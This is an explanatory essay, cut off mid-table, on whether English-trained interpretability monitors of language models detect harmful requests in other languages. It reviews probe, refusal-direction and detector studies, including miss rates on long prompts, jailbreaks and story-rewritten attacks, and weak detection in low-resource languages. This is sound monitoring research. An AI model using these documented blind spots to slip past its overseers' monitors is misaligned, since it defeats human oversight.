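# What English-only interpretability audits can show about multilingual language models

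## How internal monitors are built and what an audit of one claims

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using the tokens that came before it. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute how likely each possible next token is. Developers train one model on text in many languages, and people use it in many languages, but most of the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests is in English.

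Interpretability is the branch of research that studies the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. It began as a way to understand models, and some developers now use it to monitor them. An internal monitor reads these numbers while the model works and raises an alarm when they resemble the ones that accompany, say, a request for help with a cyberattack. An interpretability audit is an assessment of a model's safety that rests on such monitors, or on direct inspection of the model's internals. Low cost is a large part of internal monitors' appeal. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost of running the first, whereas the numbers an internal monitor needs already exist. Whether a monitor trained and tested in English also works for someone who writes in Swahili depends on what the monitor computes.

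### From activations to an alarm

A token's activation at a given layer is the vector of numbers the model computes for it at that layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that many of these studies use, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. People can seldom interpret a single one of these numbers, but the whole vector is more informative. Activations for harmful requests tend to lie in a different region of the space from activations for harmless ones, and a monitor uses this difference to tell them apart.

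A probe is a small classifier that learns where the border runs. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, follow a typical recipe. They take 450 English prompts, 200 with the label "harmful" and 250 with the label "harmless". They put each prompt into the model's chat format, run the model on it once, and save the activation of the last token at every layer. (Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the last one can carry a summary of the whole prompt.) For each layer they then fit a logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each of the 3,584 numbers, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

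p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The fitting procedure picks w and b so that p is near 1 for the harmful prompts and near 0 for the harmless ones. Because there are eight times as many weights as prompts, many choices of w would separate the training prompts perfectly, including some that rely on accidental features of the sample. Balani and Panda therefore penalize large weights, evaluate each layer on English prompts held out of the fit, and keep the layer that does best. Everything in the finished probe, including the choice of layer, comes from English prompts.

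To turn a monitor's score into an alarm, the builder needs a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for the probes that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing to answer.

A direction does a similar job with less machinery. The builder averages the activations of the harmful prompts, averages those of the harmless prompts, and subtracts one average from the other. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, write the result, scaled to length 1, as

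v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

and give each new prompt the score s = h · v, which measures how far its activation lies towards the harmful side. Nothing is fitted here beyond two averages, so a direction takes no account of how widely the prompts scatter around them; logistic regression does. Directions have a second use as well. A researcher can add v to the activations of a running model, or remove it, and see whether the model refuses more or less often. Such an intervention tests whether the model itself makes use of the direction. A monitor only reads.

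Both methods require the builder to know in advance what to look for. Dictionary features do not. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vectors d make up the dictionary, which may have tens of thousands of entries, called dictionary features. Training forces nearly all the strengths f to zero for any given token. An analyst names a feature by reading the texts on which its strength is high. The analyst can then monitor that strength or train a classifier on the strengths of many features, as the Japanese company Rakuten has done to find personal information in messages. The texts the analyst read are the only evidence for the name, so if they were all in English, the name "requests about explosives" is established only for English.

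### What the error figures measure

The most common measure of a monitor is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the harmful prompt has the higher score, with ties counting half. For example, 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones form 10,000 such pairs. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

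AUROC does not depend on the monitor's threshold. Suppose harmful English prompts score around 8, harmless ones score around 2, and the builder sets the threshold at 5. If the same two groups score around 4 and −2 in another language, the AUROC is as good as in English, but the monitor flags nothing because even the harmful prompts score below 5.

Users and developers experience a monitor through its two error rates at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the matching false-alarm rate, and choosing the threshold (calibration) is partly a policy decision. Kramár and colleagues make their policy explicit by picking the threshold that minimizes a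 weighted sum of errors. A miss counts 5, a false alarm on a suspicious-looking but innocent request counts 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, because attacks are rare and ordinary users are many. They initially gave a miss a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the monitors missed too much. With the weight at 1, their favored probe design missed 16.71% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.21% of ordinary short traffic; with the weight at 5, the figures are 8.58% and 0.7%.

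Both rates also depend on which prompts the test contains. An easy negative is a harmless prompt that looks nothing like a harmful one, such as a request for a recipe. A hard negative is harmless but worded like a harmful prompt. One hard negative in the Gemini tests asks how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in a piece of web software, a question that would suit a security class. The probe the team selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of short hard negatives. A test with only easy negatives would therefore have shown a false alarm rate almost ten times lower than the rate for prompts like the Equifax question.

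Studies sort languages into resource tiers, from high to low, by how much text or tooling exists for them, so a language's tier depends on the data a study uses. Aziz and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and count above 1% as high, 0.1% to 1% as medium, and below 0.1% as low. This share is a stand-in for the models' training data, which developers seldom disclose. Balani and Panda base their tiers on the training data of NLLB-200, a translation model. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) splits its languages into two groups by how much text each has in mC4, another collection of web text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, uses a scale of language-technology resources from 0 to 5, on which Polish gets a 4, Thai a 3, Yoruba a 2, and Tajik and Bashkir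 a 1.

The schemes classify some languages differently. Aziz and colleagues and Balani and Panda place Hindi in the middle tier, but it is in the better-supplied half of the mC4 grouping. Polish is a high-resource language by its share of Common Crawl, yet Ivanova notes that an influential earlier study listed it among its mid- and low-resource languages. Speaker numbers don't determine a language's class either. Belarusian is one class higher than Yoruba, though it has about 5 million native speakers and Yoruba has about 47 million. Two studies of "low-resource languages" may have no language in common, so it is safer to compare them language by language.

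### Monitors in use

Kramár and colleagues tested internal monitors called probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, looking for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, and they report that the findings informed the deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. Their best probes made about as few errors as a Gemini model instructed to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also describe a cascade, in which the probe settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the computing cost. The cascade immediately treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower of two thresholds. If harmful prompts in some language score too low, they never reach the more capable language model, a risk the paper does not discuss.

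In November 2026 another developer, Reflection AI, published a monitor of the same kind, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The monitor is a probe with about 350,000 adjustable parameters, trained on more than a million labelled passages from AI agents' work. It scores every token as the model reads or writes it. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records, the probe catches 93.1% of harmful test passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that reads the text. Reflection AI has built the probe into two widely used programs for serving models. In one of them, running the probe on an extra processor reduced output speed by 0.6%. With so little slowdown, a developer has little reason not to monitor everything, and its safety case can come to rely heavily on the probe.

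How far an audit's claim can be trusted depends on the range of the tests. The Gemini paper illustrates this because the team deliberately looked for failures. They trained most of their probes without long prompts and then measured misses on five kinds of attack. The table compares the simplest design, a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, with the design the team selected.

| Kind of attack | Missed by the mean linear probe | Missed by the selected probe |
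|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past safeguards) | 70.48% | 2.41% |
| Attacks that an AI model rewrote as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% |

The linear probe does somewhat worse than the selected probe on short prompts and is useless on long ones. The researchers made their long prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. A malicious request of 100 tokens is half of a 200-token prompt but only one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt. The linear probe averages over the whole prompt, so the request has almost no effect on its score in the longer one. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, which prevents the surrounding code from diluting the request. Training directly on long prompts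 also worked but took 22 times as much compute.

Nobody could have predicted the 99% from the 14%. The team found the failure because it had built a test set of long prompts, and it could then repair the probe. The paper breaks its errors down by length, number of turns, and kind of attack or harmless traffic, but it gives no error rate for any language, in the main text or the appendices. Google may have such figures, but an outside reader cannot tell whether 8.58% is close to the miss rate for requests in Portuguese, let alone Amharic. Dilution is a problem of length, so it gives no reason to expect trouble with a short prompt in Amharic. The comparison supports only the narrower point that a monitor can pass a demanding test and still fail almost completely on inputs that differ from the test inputs in one respect, and that the test result does not reveal this.

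Published research covers the world's languages unevenly, which makes it less likely that the missing tests exist elsewhere. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025), in *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, surveyed 226 papers, which they found with search terms that included every language with more than a million speakers. Only about 18 of the papers (8%) include low-resource languages. Among the papers on higher-resource languages, 30% involve Chinese, 16% German and 10% French. The survey also found that researchers typically develop a method for English or a few large languages and then apply it to others with little change. For low-resource languages, they often use off-the-shelf tools that highlight which words influenced an output, rather than studying activations.

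The 8% figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the survey covers only multilingual work and including the many English-only papers would lower the share. However, the survey's search ended in February 2025, before the recent studies that test safety probes across languages directly.

### Three claims that an audit can make

Those studies, and the audits that might draw on them, measure different things. A favorable result for an internal monitor can support a claim about representation, ranking, or alarms.

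The representation claim is that the model's activations carry the concept at all: something in them differs between harmful and harmless requests in the language at issue. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, offer a measure of one version of it. They compute the difference of means for English, r_en, and the difference of means for another language, r_ℓ, and ask how much of the English one reappears in the other:

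retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100 means that harmful and harmless prompts in a language such as Hausa are, on average, as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. Zero means there is no average difference along that direction, and a negative value means the order is reversed, with harmful prompts on average closer to the harmless end. A model with a low value might still represent harm in Hausa along another direction, which an English monitor would miss. The English direction can also rank Hausa prompts well despite a low value, because the formula doesn't include how much scores vary within each group. Even if the averages are only a tenth as far apart as in English, the scores can separate the two groups cleanly when they vary by less than that gap within each group.

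The ranking claim is that a particular monitor gives harmful cases higher scores than harmless ones. AUROC supports this claim only for the harmless cases in the test, which may be easy or hard to distinguish from harmful ones. Ranking is a stronger claim than representation, because the monitor's own weights must pick up the difference, but it doesn't establish protection. Aziz and colleagues found that in some languages, a direction derived from high-resource languages ranked prompts well, but a threshold set on the same high-resource languages was too high because harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower.

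The alarm claim is that the monitor catches most harmful cases without flagging too many harmless ones, at the threshold in use and on the traffic it receives. Supporting this claim requires both the share of harmful cases missed and the share of harmless ones flagged, because a monitor could avoid missing any harmful case by flagging everything. This is the claim that matters to a regulator or to someone an attack might hurt. It is also the hardest to establish for each language, because it requires labelled prompts in that language and a record of which ones the monitor flags at its deployed threshold.

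False assurance arises when a reader or the auditor infers one of these claims from another, or extends a claim from one language to another, without evidence. An audit might report an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts. A reader who concludes that the model's safeguards will catch harmful requests in Amharic has used a result about ranking in English to support a claim about alarms in Amharic, though every statement in the report may be true. The same error can also cause unwarranted concern. A reader who takes a low retained component in Hausa as proof that a monitor would miss harmful Hausa prompts has inferred a claim about alarms from a result about representation, without a score distribution or a threshold to connect them.

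## The case that an English-built monitor works in other languages

The optimistic view starts from how multilingual models learn. A model that learned every concept separately in each language would waste much of its capacity, so training favors a single internal version of each concept for all languages. If harmfulness is one of these shared concepts, a monitor built on English prompts detects the concept rather than the English words, and should work in any language the model handles well. Some simple algebra makes the claim precise. Suppose the activation of a prompt in language ℓ has three parts:

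h = m_ℓ + t·v + e

Here m_ℓ is a vector common to all prompts in that language, v is the harmfulness direction (of length 1), t is the strength of the harmfulness signal in this prompt, and e is everything else about it. The monitor's score is then

s = h · v = m_ℓ · v + t + e · v

The first term is the same for every prompt in the language, so it only shifts the scores relative to the English threshold. The builder can correct for this by moving the threshold by (m_ℓ − m_en) · v, where m_en is the common vector for English. This shift is a single number, which the builder can estimate from a few labelled prompts in the new language. The strongest form of the optimistic view is therefore that an English monitor needs at most a new threshold. This would be false if v pointed in another direction in some languages, if harmful and harmless prompts differed less in t, or if e · v varied more,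 because changing the threshold can't fully correct for any of these.

### Concepts that languages share inside a model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used dictionary features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the computation that the paper classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 of the 27 influenced the answer enough to appear in the paper's simplified diagrams for all three, but that matters less for a monitor, which only needs the feature to be active.

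The team then suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" that it had found with an English prompt. The model answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, but this level was similar in all three languages.

A broader test compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, the team divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers, which handle the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. The shared features were still more strongly connected to English output words than to French or Chinese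 ones. This bias toward English matters less for a monitor that reads the user's prompt in the middle layers, before the model produces its output words.

A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap between English and French features grows through a paragraph. The last sentence shared more features with its translation than the first sentence did with its own, while unrelated sentences showed the opposite trend. The researchers think the model has a richer understanding of the text by the end. If so, a monitor that reads the last token of a long prompt benefits more from this overlap than one that reads a short prompt.

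Is the shared space just English in disguise? If it were, languages unlike English might fit it badly. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 90% and 20% of the text, and one further model saw no English at all. They broke the models' computations into features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and scored each feature f by the entropy of its activity:

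H(f) = −Σ p_ℓ(f) log p_ℓ(f)

where p_ℓ(f) is the proportion of the feature's active passages that are in language ℓ. After scaling, a feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, so the shared space doesn't depend on English.

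These models are tiny by current standards, at about 178 million parameters, and none of the five languages is low-resource. Harrasse and colleagues attribute models' worse performance outside English to weak features in the late layers, weak clusters of features in the middle layers, and tokenizers that suit English. Arabic words often break into small fragments, so the first layers have to reassemble them before processing their meaning. Weak late features wouldn't affect a monitor that reads the middle layers, but weak middle clusters would directly reduce its signal.

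The case for transfer is stronger for newer models. According to *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), newer generations of models with better multilingual skills tend to rely more on neurons active across languages. In early models, these shared neurons were no more important than language-specific ones. Most direct tests of safety monitors use models one or two generations old, so they may understate how well monitors transfer across languages in current models.

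### Directions and neurons for safety

A model that shares a concept of smallness across languages doesn't necessarily share a concept of harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence on safety in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that refusal directions are largely interchangeable among languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. They also found that the directions are roughly parallel across languages, as the algebra above requires of v.

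There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if refusal already works in it, and Yoruba, which has the weakest safety behavior of the 14 languages, doesn't qualify in two of their main models. Parallel directions also don't ensure that the two groups of prompts are far apart. The researchers measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt is to its own group with how close it is to the other. A score near 1 means tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.50 in English to 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. On Gemma-2-9B, it fell only slightly, from 0.31 in English to 0.29 in German and 0.28 in Chinese. Yoruba scored 0.32 on Llama, higher than German, even though the model's safety behavior is far worse in Yoruba. The silhouette score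 is therefore a poor guide to how well safety works in a language, but the figures suggest that the spacing of the groups can change while the direction stays the same.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of neurons, less than 0.3% of the total, that contributes to safe behavior both in English and in other languages. The more safety neurons a language shared with English, the more safely the models behaved in it. *Safety Kernel* (2026) describes a similarly small set shared by several languages, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) found that strengthening English safety neurons reduced harmful responses in several other languages. These results make it more plausible that an English-built monitor detects something the model also uses in other languages. However, they concern how models behave, not how well monitors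 work, and Zhang and colleagues' finding implies that a monitor has less overlap with English to rely on in the languages where safety is weakest.

### A harmfulness direction in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an English-built monitor works in other languages. When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, either its activations don't distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or they do but the distinction fails to trigger a refusal. The answer alone doesn't show which has happened, and a monitor could help only in the second case.

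The study covers ten high-resource languages, seven medium-resource ones and six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). It extends PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang and colleagues built by running English prompts through Google Translate. The harmful prompts come from three collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Each language has 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts for training, 39 and 200 for validation, and 572 and 500 for testing. The models are the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

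The main harmfulness direction is a difference of means over the last-token activations of prompts from all ten high-resource languages and none of the low-resource ones. The researchers chose the layer where the direction had the greatest effect on refusal, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

They first measured how often the unmodified models refused harmful prompts:

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
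|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so the low figures in the last column don't come from a general failure to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which answers were refusals. When people checked 600 of its verdicts on answers in those languages, they agreed with 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labeled the answer a refusal and the human had not, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

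The direction's performance fell much less across languages than the refusal rate did. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest results were far above chance, including in several cases where the model rarely refused. These figures use the dataset's own labels, so errors by the refusal judge don't affect them. A direction built without low-resource data could therefore detect the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the activations. Still, 0.85 is a modest score for a safety monitor, since it means that in 15 of every 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmless prompt is ranked as more harmful.

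Because harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. The researchers also added the direction to the activations while the models ran. This restored many refusals, but they had to add more of it for lower-resource languages. That fits a signal that is present but too weak to trigger refusal. Such a weak signal could reflect a change in m_ℓ · v, a smaller difference in t, or both. A new threshold fully corrects only the change in m_ℓ · v.

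The researchers tested how much a new threshold helps by keeping the direction fixed and choosing a threshold for each low-resource language from a few labelled prompts. They measured the result with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a classifier misses harmful prompts and when it flags harmless ones. Thresholds from the high-resource languages often worked badly, especially for Qwen and Llama. Choosing a new threshold from one or two harmful and one or two harmless examples in the target language often clearly improved the score. With so few examples, changing the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction, as one would expect if the old direction still works and only the threshold is wrong.

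The researchers also replaced the single direction with ten, extracted from the ten languages' separate harmfulness directions, and trained a logistic regression on the ten scores. With any target-language examples available, a random direction with a threshold set on the same examples did worse for every model, so choosing a threshold doesn't explain all of the gain. For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language were almost as useful in the others. The average F1 was 0.912 when the two languages matched and 0.908 when they didn't. For Llama, the average fell from 0.804 to 0.628. A developer with labelled Swahili prompts but no Sinhala ones could therefore expect the Swahili prompts to help much more with Gemma than with Llama.

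The classifier can also steer the model, by strengthening the harmfulness direction when it labels a prompt as harmful and removing that direction otherwise. With only high-resource data, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful prompts in the low-resource languages from 43.9% to 54.5%, while the rate for harmless prompts was about 10%. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, the rates were 67.2% for harmful prompts and 12.7% for harmless ones. Llama was again the exception. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points with high-resource data alone, and grew to 41.5 only with the target-language examples. It is therefore fair to say that Gemma needs at most a new threshold, but Llama needed the target-language examples.

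On Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered, but the strengthened direction had failed to produce a refusal. In Amharic, the unmodified Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts, while the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts. An alarm that doesn't depend on the model's own refusal could have acted on those labels. On Gemma, by contrast, the classifier had labelled as harmless 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered.

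Two features of the study limit what it shows about English-built monitors. First, the main direction pools ten languages, and averaging over them may cancel out features peculiar to any one language, which an English direction would keep. Aziz and colleagues compared the pooled direction with an English one and found that the pooled direction had a stronger effect on refusal in Qwen and Gemma and a similar effect in Llama. They tested refusal in high-resource languages, so the comparison doesn't show how well an English direction would rank prompts in Burmese. Second, the harmless prompts are easy negatives, and Balani and Panda argue that harder ones would have led to a different conclusion.

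### English-only probes and other monitors

Balani and Panda's own experiment avoids the first of these limits because their probe is trained only on English. With easy negatives, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 0.977 in Amharic to 1.000 (rounded) in French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi. On Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed for many languages, the lowest score was 0.912, again in Amharic. On this kind of test, English-only training is not a serious handicap, even in the study's three low-resource languages.

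In a five-week project in January 2026, Ivan Wiryadi tested a monitor with a different target. It uses probes that McKenzie and colleagues had developed to detect high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations that could lead to serious harm. Wiryadi translated the test sets into Indonesian, which was not in the probes' training data, and ran the probes without retraining them. The mean AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on both models, from 0.9046 to 0.8957 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.8972 to 0.8873 on Gemma 3 12B.

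Performance dropped much more, by 6 to 13%, when the probes, which were trained on synthetic conversations, were tested on more natural ones. Wiryadi concludes that this gap is the more pressing concern for deployment. The Indonesian results support this, so a developer with money for only one improvement should probably spend it on more realistic training data before retraining the probe in Indonesian. A monitor that does badly on real Indonesian conversations might also do almost as badly on real English ones, so language may not be the main cause of its failures.

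A test on translated text in one language can't support a more general conclusion. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet and has plenty of text on the web, so it is a fairly easy case. A loss of 0.01 there doesn't predict the loss in Amharic, where language could well become the larger problem. Translation keeps the content constant, so a change in the score reflects the language and not the topic. But the result is English content in Indonesian words, without the slang, local references and mixing of languages found in real conversations. Aziz and colleagues used machine translation, as did Balani and Panda. This may make transfer look better than it is if the phrasing stays close to the English original, or worse if prompts are mistranslated.

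Aziz and colleagues partly address this with two further test sets. MultiJail contains harmful prompts translated by native speakers. IndoSafety covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, with prompts that native speakers wrote or edited, some of them about local religious and political tensions. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful prompts and the share of harmless prompts that a classifier gets right. Their best classifier for Gemma reached 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. With one labelled example per class, the best classifiers on IndoSafety reached 0.893 for Qwen and only 0.713 for Llama. These results are better evidence than a machine-translated test, but only for harmful prompts. The harmless prompts were still translated Alpaca instructions, so the tests provide little evidence about false alarms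 on ordinary Javanese conversation.

Instead of hoping that a monitor reads shared concepts, a builder can look for the layer where they are most shared. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, compared English sentences e with their translations l at each layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way:

U = average similarity of (e_i, l_i) − average similarity of (e_i, l_j), for i ≠ j

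A high U means that a sentence resembles its own translation much more than it resembles unrelated sentences. U was highest at layer 57 of 81, and classifiers built there were more accurate than those built at the other three layers tested. They averaged 73.4% over four toxicity tests, compared with 59.1% at the last layer. The finished classifier averaged 86.22% accuracy across 53 natural languages, and 81.88% across the languages and artificial ciphers absent from its training.

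Verma and colleagues trained the classifier on half of their languages, so the result shows that a monitor can work in languages it wasn't trained on, but not that English training is enough. Accuracy also tended to be higher in languages where the underlying model was better at the simple task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The optimistic view predicts this, since a monitor can't detect a concept that the model fails to form. The pattern is also somewhat reassuring about the languages where monitors fail, because a model that barely understands a request may give a less useful answer to it, but the classifier's accuracy and the model's skill don't match exactly, which limits the reassurance.

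Hallucination detectors, which flag when a model states falsehoods as fact, provide a comparison with work on harmful requests. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested three detectors on four models. The models' task accuracy fell sharply in low-resource languages, but the detectors' accuracy often fell several times less. Signs of a model's uncertainty seem to survive in languages where its knowledge is poor. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that for most models, detectors trained on English and tested on Arabic did better than those trained on Arabic and tested on English. This suggests that English is a good choice when a detector can be trained in only one language, although the two directions used different datasets, which may account for some of the difference.

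However, Datta and colleagues also found that the detectors worked well within one language, or when trained on several, but did not transfer reliably to a new language without training examples from it. If the same is true of harmful requests, a developer would need enough labelled data in each language to retrain the monitor, which is more than the few examples needed to set a threshold.

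## The case that an English-built monitor fails in low-resource languages

The pessimistic view is that an English-built monitor fails to detect harm in languages with little training text. A model could share concepts such as "small" across all its languages and still represent harm in Hausa too weakly, or along too different a direction, for the monitor to detect.

*Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that an English-built monitor fails in low-resource languages. The study trained probes on five small models, separately in each of 16 languages, to tell true statements about the locations of cities from false ones. With Gemma-7B, the probes were right 99% of the time in English and German, but only 81% in Burmese, 76% in Hindi and 54% in Oriya. The weights of probes for low-resource languages also tended to resemble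 the English weights less. That is weak evidence that the concepts differ between languages, because probes with more weights than training sentences can reach similar results with quite different weights.

The study trained each probe on its own language, so it tests whether the models represent truth in Oriya at all, not whether an English probe would work there. The models are also several generations old, but one result is still relevant to the newer work. Chinese, which the study counts as high-resource, scored 76% on Gemma-7B, the same as Hindi, so the amount of text didn't fully explain the results even then.

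### A detector that transfers badly even to German

Datta and colleagues measured transfer directly by testing hallucination detectors. Their main detector is a small neural network that reads the model's last layer as the model produces the first token of an answer, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. One task, Capitals, consists of questions such as "What is the capital of Irion County?" in five languages. The table shows the AUROC on this task, averaged over four models, for the version of the detector that reads the outputs of attention (the part of a layer that mixes in information from earlier tokens).

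| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The paper reports losses from English-only training of more than 19% in German, 29% in Hindi, 26% in Bengali and 34% in Urdu, but it divides each drop by the lower of the two scores. As a share of the same-language score, the losses are about 16%, 23%, 21% and 26%. But percentages of the AUROC understate the damage, because random guessing already scores 0.5. English-only training removed half the detector's advantage over guessing in German, and about 80% in Hindi, 70% in Bengali and 90% in Urdu.

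German has more text on the web than almost any language except English, so a shortage of text can't explain why the detector did so badly in German. On a second task, about which country a place is in, German had the largest drop of the four languages, from 0.88 to 0.62, while Bengali fell from 0.83 to 0.62. Model size doesn't explain the losses either, since on Capitals the English-trained detector was no better on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than on one with 8 billion.

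The detector more likely fails because it reads the last layer, which prepares the next token. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that models share the fewest features across languages in their first and last layers. When a model is about to write a place name in Hindi, its last layer is preparing Devanagari characters, which were absent from an English-trained detector's training data. The results on multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Those prompts ask the model to start with the letter A, B, C or D in every language, and English-only training did much less harm. On science questions, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.70 in German, from 0.69 to 0.62 in Hindi and from 0.64 to 0.62 in Bengali. Multiple-choice questions also differ from the capitals task in other ways, so only a test at the middle layers could settle whether the choice of layer is the cause. If it is, a monitor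 that reads the user's prompt in the middle layers should lose less than these detectors did.

Datta and colleagues use invented numbers to show how a detector can fail in a language whose activations contain all the necessary information. In English, wrong answers score around −5 and correct ones around 5. In Urdu, wrong answers score around 10 and correct ones around −10. The scores separate correct from wrong answers perfectly in both languages, but the English rule misclassifies nearly every Urdu answer, and changing the threshold doesn't help because the order is reversed. Something similar happened with the smallest model, Mistral-7B, where the English-trained detector's AUROC for capital cities in Urdu was 0.41, worse than guessing. In most cases, though, the order was mostly lost rather than reversed.

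Training on all five languages nearly restored the same-language scores, so the information was there and training on English alone had missed it. A neural network can learn a somewhat different rule for each language, so this result doesn't show that one direction serves all five. Some of the labels are wrong because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer, and spelling variants in Hindi or Urdu often failed to match. But the same-language detectors still scored about 0.70 with the same faulty labels.

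### Harmful requests in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues studied harmful requests instead of wrong answers, and read the prompt in a middle layer. They used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, wrote a second version of each prompt as people in their community would phrase it, and checked one another's work. The resulting dataset, LoDNA, pairs each literal translation with a localized prompt that has the same harmful intent. In some pairs the difference is small. For example, a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account uses "bandia" for "fake" in the literal version and "feki" in the localized one.

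The study covers four models, but it analyzes activations in one of them, AfriqueQwen, only through two-dimensional plots. For the other three, the researchers computed the retained component, which measures how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless prompts reappears in another language. The table gives the percentages at layer 16, first for literal prompts and then for localized ones.

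| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
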